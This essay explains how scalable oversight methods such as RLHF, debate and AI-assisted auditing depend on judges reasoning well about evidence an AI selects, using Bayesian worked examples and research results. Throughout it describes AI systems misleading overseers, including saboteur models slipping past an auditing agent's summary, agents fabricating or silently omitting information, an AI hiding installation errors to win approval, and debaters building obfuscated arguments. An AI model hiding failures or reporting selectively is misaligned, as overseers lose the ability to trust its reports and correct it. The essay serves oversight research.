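# How scalable oversight proposals assume rational overseers facing selectively chosen evidence

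## Judging from evidence that someone else has chosen

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the supervised task. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand. Nobody can check such work line by line, so in scalable oversight proposals a person judges something smaller, such as an answer, an argument, a summary or a report.

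Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is already in wide use. People compare or score a model's outputs, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that this relies on a person's ability to judge what the model produces. Other proposals try to strengthen that person. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced debate in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modeling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. It works in stages: the user trains an assistant on a narrow task,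 then relies on its summaries and background information to evaluate the next, more capable system. In AI-assisted auditing, an AI agent probes another model for hidden or unintended behaviour, and a person draws conclusions from what the agent reports. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented production use of scalable oversight protocols at frontier labs, though Anthropic does audit its models with AI agents before release.

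In all four, a judge (or overseer) reaches a conclusion from material selected by an AI system, the presenter. The presenter's choices can affect that conclusion even if it isn't trying to deceive. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran Anthropic's auditing agent on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. The agent's notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly. Its overall report flagged only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence on the other two was lost as the agent summarized thousands of transcripts. A human auditor caught them by going back to the transcripts.

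### Two ways to apply Bayes' rule

Suppose the judge wants to know whether a program is sound (S) or faulty (F), and receives a message m. Bayes' rule in odds form is

$$\frac{P(S\mid m)}{P(F\mid m)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(F)}\times\frac{P(m\mid S)}{P(m\mid F)}$$

The left side is the odds after the message, and the first factor on the right is the odds before it. The second factor, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the message was in each case. Only this factor causes difficulty, because "the probability of the message" can mean two things.

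A selection-naive judge takes it to mean the probability of the items in m, as if somebody had drawn them at random. A selection-aware judge takes it to mean the probability that this presenter would show m:

$$P(m\mid S)=\sum_{e}P(e\mid S)\,\sigma(m\mid e)$$

The sum is over every body of evidence e that the presenter might hold, and the selection rule σ(m | e) is the probability that a presenter holding e shows m. The denominator is the same sum with F in place of S.

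Statisticians have long distinguished between learning a fact and learning that someone reported it. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern describe a naive judge as working in too small a space, which contains the possible facts but not the protocol by which somebody reports them. In their example, the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. Conditioning only on the car not being behind that door leaves the two closed doors equally likely, but conditioning on the host having opened it, given that he always reveals a goat, puts the car behind the other closed door with probability 2/3. In economics, *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) uses the matching term "naive belief" for what a receiver would think if the sender had disclosed the outcome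 of every experiment.

### Ten tests, three of them shown

The program is equally likely to be sound or faulty. An AI runs ten independent tests on it, each of which passes with probability 0.9 if the program is sound and 0.6 if it is faulty. The AI shows the judge three passes whenever it has at least three, picking at random if it has more. The judge sees three passes.

For the naive judge, each pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Three passes multiply them by 3.375, so the judge puts the probability that the program is sound at 3.375/4.375, or about 77%.

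The aware judge asks how often the AI would have had three passes to show. With a sound program, it practically always would. With a faulty one, the chances of getting zero, one or two passes out of ten are roughly 0.0001, 0.0016 and 0.0106, so the AI has at least three passes with probability 0.988. Because the AI could show three passes almost as often with a faulty program as with a sound one, the likelihood ratio is only 1/0.988, or 1.012, and the probability that the program is sound rises from 50% to 50.3%.

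A full report of nine passes and one failure gives a probability of about 91%, because the nine passes multiply the odds by 38.4 and the failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, for a product of 9.6. A full report of six passes and four failures gives about 4%. Under its selection rule, an AI with either set of results would show the judge the same three passes, and every item the judge saw would be true.

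Selective reporting leads to worse decisions when the judge approves any program that seems at least 70% likely to be sound. With full reports, the judge approves programs with nine or more passes, which include about 5% of faulty programs and 74% of sound ones. The naive judge who sees three chosen passes approves 99% of the faulty programs. The aware judge approves nothing, because a program with three chosen passes seems only 50.3% likely to be sound. Knowing that the passes were chosen protects the judge from being fooled, but the judge still lacks the other seven results.

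The naive calculation is right exactly when the presenter is equally likely to send the message in every possible world where the message is true. Grünwald and Halpern give this condition, which statisticians call "coarsening at random". The AI in the example violates it. The AI is certain to show a particular three tests if only those three passed, but has a one in 120 chance of showing them if all ten passed. It is therefore more likely to show those three when few other tests passed, which happens more often when the program is faulty. An AI would satisfy the condition if it had picked its three tests before running any and would have reported failures too.

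The same three passes can thus support very different conclusions:

| How the AI came to show three passes | Probability that the program is sound |
|---|---|
| It picked three tests in advance and reports whatever happened | 77% |
| It ran ten and shows three passes whenever it has three | 50% |
| It ran ten and shows every pass but no failures | 0.02% |

In the table's last row, three passes mean seven failures. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, makes this point with the example of someone who flips a coin of unknown bias ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The right conclusion could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. He also warns against the opposite mistake of rejecting every argument because somebody filtered it. The table supports this warning, since an AI that always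 shows every pass and hides every failure doesn't mislead anyone who knows its rule and that it ran ten tests.

### Three assumptions about the judge

To get from the three passes to the right answer, a judge has to do three things, and a proposal that relies on the judge's verdict may assume any of them. The later sections cover which ones each proposal needs.

Accurate reading is the assumption that the judge interprets each item correctly, regardless of its length, order or tone. This assumption can fail even when the AI withholds nothing. Suppose the AI has six passes and four failures and reports all ten, but two of the failures are deep in long, cheerfully worded logs, and the judge counts them as passes. The judge then reasons from eight passes and two failures and reaches 62%, when the evidence supports 4%.

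Allowance for selection is the assumption that the judge's conclusion takes into account that someone chose the items, and what was left out. The judge in the main example reaches 77% only because this assumption fails. That judge reads each pass correctly, and may know that the AI ran ten tests and shows only passes, but still multiplies the odds by 3.375. Irving and colleagues built a judge of this type for their first debate experiment. They trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels, then let the debaters choose which pixels it saw. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, but the classifier's training had not included pixels chosen to mislead it.

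Knowledge of the presenter is the assumption that the judge knows what evidence the presenter may hold, what its goal is and how it selects what to report. Without this knowledge, a judge can allow for selection, calculate correctly and still get the wrong answer. A judge who wrongly believes the AI ran only three tests and reported them all gets 77%, the naive answer. If the AI really did run only three tests and report them all, 77% is correct, and a judge who suspects seven hidden results wrongly stays at 50%. A judge who gives the two possibilities even odds gets 59%, which is reasonable given the uncertainty but isn't the correct answer in either case.

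This third assumption is probably the hardest to secure against an AI that knows more than its overseer. Grünwald and Halpern note that it is often unclear what else a speaker could have said, let alone with what probability, and that people may notice they need such a model only after hearing the message. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes update rules for a judge who does not know the selection mechanism, but a judge who can't rule out any row of the table has little to hold on to. In the economic models, too, the damage depends on this kind of ignorance. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, studies a sender who drops observations from a large dataset in front of a receiver who does not know how large it was. The more uncertain the receiver is about the size, the more room the sender has to pass off a bad state as a good one. If the receiver knows the size,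 attempts to mislead unravel, because a sceptic can read the gaps. (The AI in the example never adapts to sceptics. With nine passes in hand and an aware judge to convince, it would do better to show all nine.)

Even when all three assumptions hold, the judge may not get a good outcome. Bayesian persuasion, a branch of economics, studies how a sender who commits in advance to what it will reveal can steer even a receiver who reasons perfectly.

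### Selection, lying and style

Selecting evidence differs from lying. If the AI reported a failed test as a pass, the judge could find out by rerunning it. But rerunning the three chosen tests would only confirm that they pass. Economists call evidence verifiable when a sender can withhold it but not falsify it, and Gao observes that it is easier to verify that data are real than that they are complete. Dai and colleagues give an example from drug companies, citing a count of 4,209 clinical trials with results due to the US Food and Drug Administration, of which about 41% reported within the one-year limit. They add that outright falsification is less common and usually brings harsher penalties.

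AI agents both fabricate information and omit it from their reports. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave agents tasks that depended on a file they could not open. In one task, Kimi-k2 fabricated an answer 97.5% of the time, guessing or simulating it instead of reporting the failure. In another, 90% of the time GLM-4.5 took its answer from a different file without saying so. That answer could be accurate, but the report would still be misleading because it omitted the change of file.

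*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tests how much an AI can persuade people without lying. Participants talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of; fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories false. When the model was free to use any argument for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When it was told to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.6 points. That average understates the effect of accurate but selective arguments, because the model often refused or ended up arguing against the theory under the second instruction. When it did argue for the theory, the effect was 64% as large as without the constraint. Fact-checks still rated 5.9% of the constrained model's claims false, but belief also rose by about 5 points in the most accurate quarter of the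 conversations.

The experiment does not show how much of that came from leaving things out and how much from persuasive style, which affects how accurately the judge reads the items but not which items there are. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, had AI systems select true fragments of news and arrange them into posts that hinted at a rumour without stating it. Twelve of the fourteen language models that read the posts accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. One set of posts on the 2015 Charlie Hebdo attack placed a police officer at the scene early on and later reported his death. From this, one model concluded with 92% confidence that he was the first victim, which no post had said. Selection also contributed to these results, but the models accepted fewer rumours when the researchers dropped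 the step that ordered the fragments.

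## The evaluator assumed by reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF has to turn people's choices into a numerical reward, and it usually does so with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If G(A) and G(B) are the true values of two outputs, the chance that the evaluator prefers A is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,[G(A)-G(B)]}}$$

The constant β measures how consistent the evaluator is. With β = 1, an evaluator picks each of two equally good outputs half the time. If one output is better by 1 point, the evaluator picks it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 3 points, 95% of the time. Papers on RLHF often call such an evaluator "Boltzmann-rational".

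Training uses the formula to infer values from choices. The logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B, divided by β, is the difference in value between them. Enough comparisons therefore determine all the values except for a constant added to every one, which doesn't affect which output is best.

The formula allows for a lot of error, as long as the error is random. An evaluator who picks the worse of two outputs 27% of the time still gives usable data, because the other 73% of choices are correct. The formula excludes an evaluator who picks the worse output more than half the time. Suppose 73% of evaluators choose the worse of two programs because the AI left a failed test out of its report. The formula has no term for what the evaluators saw, so the reward model learns that the worse program is better by 1 point. More comparisons make that wrong estimate more precise. RLHF therefore assumes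 that choices favour the better output on average, which is what accurate reading, allowance for selection and knowledge of the presenter are supposed to ensure.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns when the evaluator sees only part of what the AI did. In their model, the AI's work is a sequence of states s, such as the condition of a computer after each command. The evaluator sees only observations o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened. The apparent value of an observation is the average true value of the state sequences that might lie behind it, weighted by that belief:

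$$V(o)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid o)\,G(s)$$

The evaluator then chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with V(o) in place of the true value. This evaluator is still very capable. It has a clear idea of what matters, calculates averages correctly and makes only random mistakes. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic.

Standard RLHF, however, treats the choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. Write O(s) for the observation that state sequence s produces, and take some other sequence s′ as a fixed point of comparison. Running the formula backwards gives the learned value

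$$\tilde G(s)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P(s\succ s')}{P(s'\succ s)}+\tilde G(s')=V(O(s))+\text{constant}$$

The reward model has learned how good the work looks. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy π (the AI's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average apparent value, J_obs, when the developer wanted the highest average true value, J:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[V(O(s))\big]\qquad\qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[G(s)\big]$$

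J and J_obs can favour different policies, and Lang and colleagues define two ways the result can be bad. Their overestimation error is how much better work looks than it is, and their underestimation error is how much worse it looks. A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to the truly best policy, if it raises the average overestimation error and scores higher on J_obs. It shows overjustification, relative to the same policy, if it lowers the average underestimation error but scores lower on J. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving to an adviser that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

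Whenever RLHF settles on a policy that is not truly the best, the evaluator must overestimate that policy more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both. For any policy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals J_obs − J, the policy's value as the evaluator perceives it minus its true value. The chosen policy has at least as high a J_obs as the best policy and a lower J, so its difference is larger, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. The argument does not assume that the AI intends anything.

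### The hidden installation error

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The AI can also suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. Hiding a failure subtracts a further r points, because the user would rather know about it.

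An evaluator who sees a log that shows the drivers but nothing about CUDA can explain it in two ways. The AI may have stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1 point, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error, for a total of −4 − r. Let p_H be the probability the evaluator assigns to the hidden failure.

Suppose installation succeeds half the time, r = 1 and p_H = 0.5. A visible failure is worth −4, and the evaluator values it correctly. A hidden failure is worth −5, but the evaluator values it at −2, halfway between 1 and −5. With β = 1, the evaluator prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 88% of the time, compared with 27% if the evaluator had a full view of the computer.

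| Policy | True value | Value to an evaluator with p_H = 0.5 | Value to an evaluator who knows the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |

RLHF selects the policy of hiding errors because it appears to be worth the most, at 4.5 points, although logging errors is actually worth more. This is deceptive inflation, and the evaluator overestimates the policy's value by 1.5 points on average. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the general result as a condition on evaluation error. A worse policy can score highest only if the evaluator's errors favour it by at least as much as it loses in true value. Here the errors favour hiding by 1.5 points, and hiding loses 0.5 points in true value.

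The threshold follows from comparing the two kinds of failure. A hidden failure looks like 1 − p_H(5 + r), and a visible one looks like −4, so hiding pays whenever

$$p_H<\frac{5}{5+r}$$

With r = 1, the AI learns to report errors only if the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Lang and colleagues trained policies on a simulated evaluator's choices, varying r and p_H, and the policies' behaviour switched at the values the formula predicts.

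A more suspicious evaluator doesn't always produce a better policy. If installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop after the drivers and collect 1 point, but an evaluator with p_H = 0.9 values the resulting log at −4.4. The same evaluator correctly values trying to install CUDA with errors logged at −2.5. The AI therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, in order to show that it isn't hiding a failed one, which is called overjustification. With a more trusting evaluator, the AI goes back to hiding errors. When the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no value of p_H makes RLHF choose to stop. If the installation fails, hiding errors produces the same silent log as stopping would, and if it works, the log is impressive.

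All these results hold the evaluator's beliefs fixed while the policy changes. The 50% suspicion might have been exactly right before training, if silent logs came equally often from stopping and from hiding. Once training has produced an AI that always tries to install CUDA and hides its errors, every silent log conceals a failure, but the evaluator still gives that explanation a probability of 50%. Collecting fresh comparisons would not correct this by itself, since the new silent logs look just like the old ones. The evaluator would have to inspect the computer. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J for an ideal Bayesian who knows the policy and the environment, as in the table's last column, though they consider this unrealistic. (The later section on Bayesian persuasion starts from a receiver who has that knowledge.)

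So the third assumption, knowledge of the presenter, fails here. The evaluator reads the log accurately and allows that the AI may have hidden something, but is wrong about how often this AI hides things.

### Tests with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for such an effect in people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two models, both small and now old. They trained Llama-2-7B to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice, and Deepseek-Coder-7B to solve programming problems. For the story questions, they used two reward models, one trained on human ratings of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly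 check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 computer science and engineering students to judge the programs. The first group had the story and three minutes per answer, while the students could run tests and had ten minutes per program. Correctness barely changed after RLHF, but approval rose in all three set-ups. False positives, in the last column, are incorrect outputs that the evaluators accepted as correct.

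| Set-up | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | False positives, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

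The evaluators' comments suggest several causes. The trained model selected passages from the story that supported a wrong answer, but it also invented quotations and statistics. It argued more consistently than the untrained model, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests evaluators wrote. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, so it can't show how much of the rise came from selection.

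Many later papers cited the result as evidence of what ordinary RLHF does. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll give good reasons to doubt that reading in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found in the code for the question-answering task that the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. The model being trained received only the first 482 tokens (word fragments) of stories that average about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough to settle the question, and it classified 86–88% of them as insufficient. In their reruns of the original set-up, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

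They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena type of reward model, using the newer Llama 3.1, step-by-step reasoning and full stories for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators can't check long texts either. That may be true of some evaluation, but the original paper doesn't mention the restriction and presents the pipeline as standard.

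The critique by Chandna and colleagues also has gaps, because they did not repeat the human study or retrain with the other reward model. They found milder truncation in the programming task, where roughly 30% of problem descriptions were too long for the model's input, but did not rerun that task. When they kept the new model but made the missing information inaccessible again, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall, which they interpret as the absence of reward hacking. But accuracy started at 49% with two options, so it had little room to fall.

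The human figures remain a valid measurement of how people judged those particular models, but they no longer provide much evidence about how often a competent RLHF pipeline produces such models. In a sense, the experiment accidentally tested partial observability. The reward model scored work about a story it had no access to, training rewarded what looked good, and accuracy improved once both the reward model and the trained model had access to the story.

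*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar divergence from a different set-up. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48%. On a test in which the AI advises shoppers, four kinds of misleading language became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Paltering is the closest of the four to selective evidence, and it rose by only 4.1% on a second test, of political neutrality. Chandna and colleagues, whose doubt concerns feedback from paid annotators, accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users.

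### Whether a label records a stable judgment

The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes that evaluators have settled preferences, which their labels reflect. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a method from psychology called choice blindness, in which the experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

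Participants made their choices before the swap, with both responses in view, and RLHF would record those choices, so the 91% is not an error rate for labels. The explanation page showed only one response, so some people may have forgotten which text was which, and some explanations still matched the original choice. Wu did not ask people to make the same comparison again, which would have measured stability directly. The study does show that a person's explanation is poor evidence of why they chose something, which is a problem for audits that ask raters for their reasons. More direct evidence about the labels is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Low agreement can come from close pairs, careless raters or real differences of taste, and only some of these are errors.

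### What averaging, training and tools can fix

A defender of RLHF can reply that nobody expects individual evaluators to be reliable. Random errors cancel over many comparisons, developers can train raters, and raters can use tools. Each of these reduces only some kinds of error.

Averaging works well on independent mistakes. If each of 25 evaluators has a 73% chance of picking the better output, the majority picks it about 99% of the time. But in the installation example, evaluators who share the same 50% suspicion each prefer the hidden failure with probability 88%, so the larger the panel, the more likely the majority is to be wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes the same point about flattery. Even with unlimited data, the learned reward can favour agreement if people on average prefer responses that agree with a user over responses that correct the user. In *Rater State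 Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that stressful working conditions could push many raters in the same direction, but they have not measured such a shift.

Wu also trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels. Reversing labels at random weakens a preference without changing its direction. For example, reversing 16% of labels turns a 73% preference into 66%. But with limited data, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when 16% of labels were wrong for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. Which labels were wrong mattered more than how many. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the clearest preferences left the signal largely intact, but reversing the 30% with the least clear preferences nearly destroyed it. If presenters gain most from selective evidence when the right answer is unclear, they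 would influence the labels that do more damage when wrong.

Training raters can make them more suspicious and correct known misreadings, but it can't teach them how suspicious to be of an AI whose habits are changing. In the unlikely installation example, no fixed level of suspicion works. Lang and colleagues also construct an example in which no rule for choosing between observations would lead RLHF to the best policy, because the best outcome looks identical to a worse one. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) explores the alternative of leaving raters as they are and correcting for their beliefs when learning the reward, which a later section covers.

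Tools help the evaluator more when they provide new information. The programming evaluators of Wen and colleagues could run any test they liked, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), yet made more mistakes. The training had rewarded the model for passing the kind of simple test they tended to write. A log that the AI could not suppress would solve the installation example completely, since it would reveal hidden failures. Li and colleagues apply this approach to AI agents by training a monitor that reads the full record of an agent's actions and reports deception. A second model checks the monitor's claims against the record and penalises the agent for the claims that the record supports. On agents with 4 to 8 billion parameters, their method reduced deception 26% more than the best alternative they tried. Their guarantee holds only if the checker's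 errors stay below a set limit and the penalty outweighs what the agent gains by deceiving.

Even a complete record of an AI's work doesn't show its later consequences. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes the problem Lang and colleagues study from that of evaluators who mispredict the consequences of advice, such as a user who is pleased with a recommendation but later regrets the purchase. A complete record also helps only evaluators who have time to read it. Lang and colleagues expect partial observation to become the normal case, largely because people need more time to check everything an AI does as its tasks become more complex.

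## The judge assumed by debate

In Irving and colleagues' debate game, two AI systems each state an answer to a question and then argue before a human judge. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each system to win as often as it can. Nobody tells either system to defend a false answer, and both may give the same answer.

The proposal depends on the empirical claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, each system does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can and exposing whatever the other has left out.

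Suppose the question is where the judge should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may feel certain after any of these statements and still be wrong, because they forgot about the passport or didn't know about the faster service. The debate therefore continues, with each side responsible for working out what the other has left out, until one side resigns because it believes nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind.

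A full answer would also cover Alaska's summers, Hawaii and much else, but a debate follows a single line of argument. Its outcome is evidence about the arguments left out only because both sides picked the strongest moves they could find. Similarly, a novice who can count the score at the end of a game of Go learns something about which of two masters is stronger.

### A judge who checks one small claim

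Irving and colleagues support the proposal with a theorem from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. They replace the human judge with a fixed algorithm H, which reads the question q and the debaters' statements and returns 1 if Alice wins or 0 if Bob does. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power. With perfect play, Alice wins exactly when

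$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until H returns 1. For any problem in PSPACE (problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes), there is an H for which perfect play gives the right answer. A judge who evaluates one AI's answer with no opponent, as in RLHF, can judge only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found.

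A debate about counting primes shows how little the judge has to do. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and she says 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The second figure should be 10, so Bob picks that half. Alice splits it again, Bob again picks the half with the false count, and after about seven rounds she is claiming that a single number, such as 91, is prime. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the previous count and that 91 is 7 × 13. For numbers up to 2ⁿ, the debate takes about n rounds.

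Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much of a debate the judge must read. If Alice writes out every step of a computation with about a million logic gates, the judge needs to read 23 bits. Twenty identify the gate Bob disputes, and three give Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. For any problem that debate can efficiently decide, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length, again assuming all-powerful debaters.

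The same device would fix the problem in the earlier example of the ten software tests. Suppose the program passes six tests and the AI wants to claim that it passes at least nine. If the rules make the AI state a result for every test, at least three of its stated results must be false. An opponent names one of them, and the judge reruns that test. A selection-naive judge and a selection-aware judge now reach the same verdict, because a failed test refutes the AI's stated result however the judge came to see it. The judge must check one small claim accurately, but doesn't have to allow for selection or know anything about the presenter, because an opponent playing optimally will point out a false result.

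### Conditions on the opponent, the evidence and the judge

The opponent must be able to find the flaw. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies he can't refute, so Irving and colleagues propose training a model against a copy of itself to keep the two evenly matched. The opponent must also gain by exposing the flaw, so the game is zero-sum. If the judge rewarded both sides for seeming honest, the two could agree on a consistent set of lies.

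Any evidence the debaters reveal must be genuine. Debate cannot settle whether a coin landed heads if nobody can show the coin. But a tiny amount of genuine evidence may be enough. Irving and colleagues tried a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, argue about it in ordinary language, and may each reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice says that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye, Bob has to explain the green some other way, perhaps as a blade of grass. Alice can reply that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. In these informal trials, lying proved extremely difficult against players who knew the game.

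The judge must also be competent enough. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, people's tendency to evaluate an argument by what they already believe rather than by its logic. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. The problem is that the judge misreads evidence, so more of it won't help if the judge misreads that too. The theorem suggests that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit debate. Whether people reach that threshold is an empirical question, which a later section on human judges covers. Possible remedies include majority votes, training, giving better judges more weight, and avoiding questions that people judge badly. Strong debaters would probably also learn to influence the bias, which helps only if reducing it is easier than amplifying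 it.

Random processes create a further difficulty that does involve selection. Suppose the debate is about how such a process will typically turn out, and Alice presents one run of it. She can choose the result of each random step so that every step is plausible but the whole run is extremely unlikely, like 100 coin flips that all come up heads. Bob can't point to any single step as false, and a judge who checks one step will accept it. To see the problem, the judge would have to take into account that Alice chose the results. Irving and colleagues left this case unsolved.

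### Digits judged from a few pixels

In their only formal experiment, the judge was the image classifier mentioned earlier, which had been trained on randomly chosen pixels. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns showing the judge nonzero pixels (points on the pen stroke), for a total of six or four, and the judge saw nothing else. The debaters were search procedures rather than trained models, and they chose each pixel by trying out 10,000 continuations on the judge itself.

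| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side's wins, liar may switch digits | Honest side's wins, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

This judge is selection-naive, since it treated pixels chosen by adversaries as if they were random. Irving and colleagues deliberately kept it fixed. Training it together with the debaters might have made it selection-aware, but that would have required knowing the true digit in each debate, and debate is supposed to work where nobody knows the answer. The honest side still won most games, so an opponent can make up for much of the judge's naivety. (Theorists have since studied a similar game, feature debate, which comes up in the section on opposing presenters.)

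The last column gives the paper's headline results, but the column before it is the fairer comparison with the judge alone, since in both the judge picks the most likely of all ten digits. On that comparison, debate adds 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. When the liar has to name a digit in advance, the judge has the easier task of comparing only the two digits under debate. The liar can still choose the best of the nine possible lies, but can no longer switch to whichever false digit best fits the revealed pixels. Making the liar commit to a claim before the evidence is revealed therefore protects a naive judge, though the experiment doesn't separate this benefit from that of the easier comparison.

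Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. The best proof that a 5 is not an 8 is a blank space where an 8 would have ink. The honest debater could not show one, so the judge would have had to infer it from what was missing. A selection-aware judge might have done so by noticing that the debater arguing for an 8 never revealed a pixel from the parts of the loops that a 5 lacks.

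### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics problems. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but knew little physics. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, most of which Barnes and Christiano could fix. One was to make a set of claims that were each true but misleading together. This worked because the opponent had to pick one claim to dispute, and none of them was false. Barnes and Christiano added a question about which answer the claims as a whole supported, and let opponents dispute that. The fix works against selective evidence, but the judge has to answer a harder question than whether one claim is true.

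They found no fix for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. In formal logic, a dishonest debater can build one for a false claim F by picking a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true and asserting both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, but only someone who knows whether A is true can tell which. The debater then defends each of them in the same way, with further uncertain statements. After ten rounds the argument has 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false, and each step is equally likely to be the false one.

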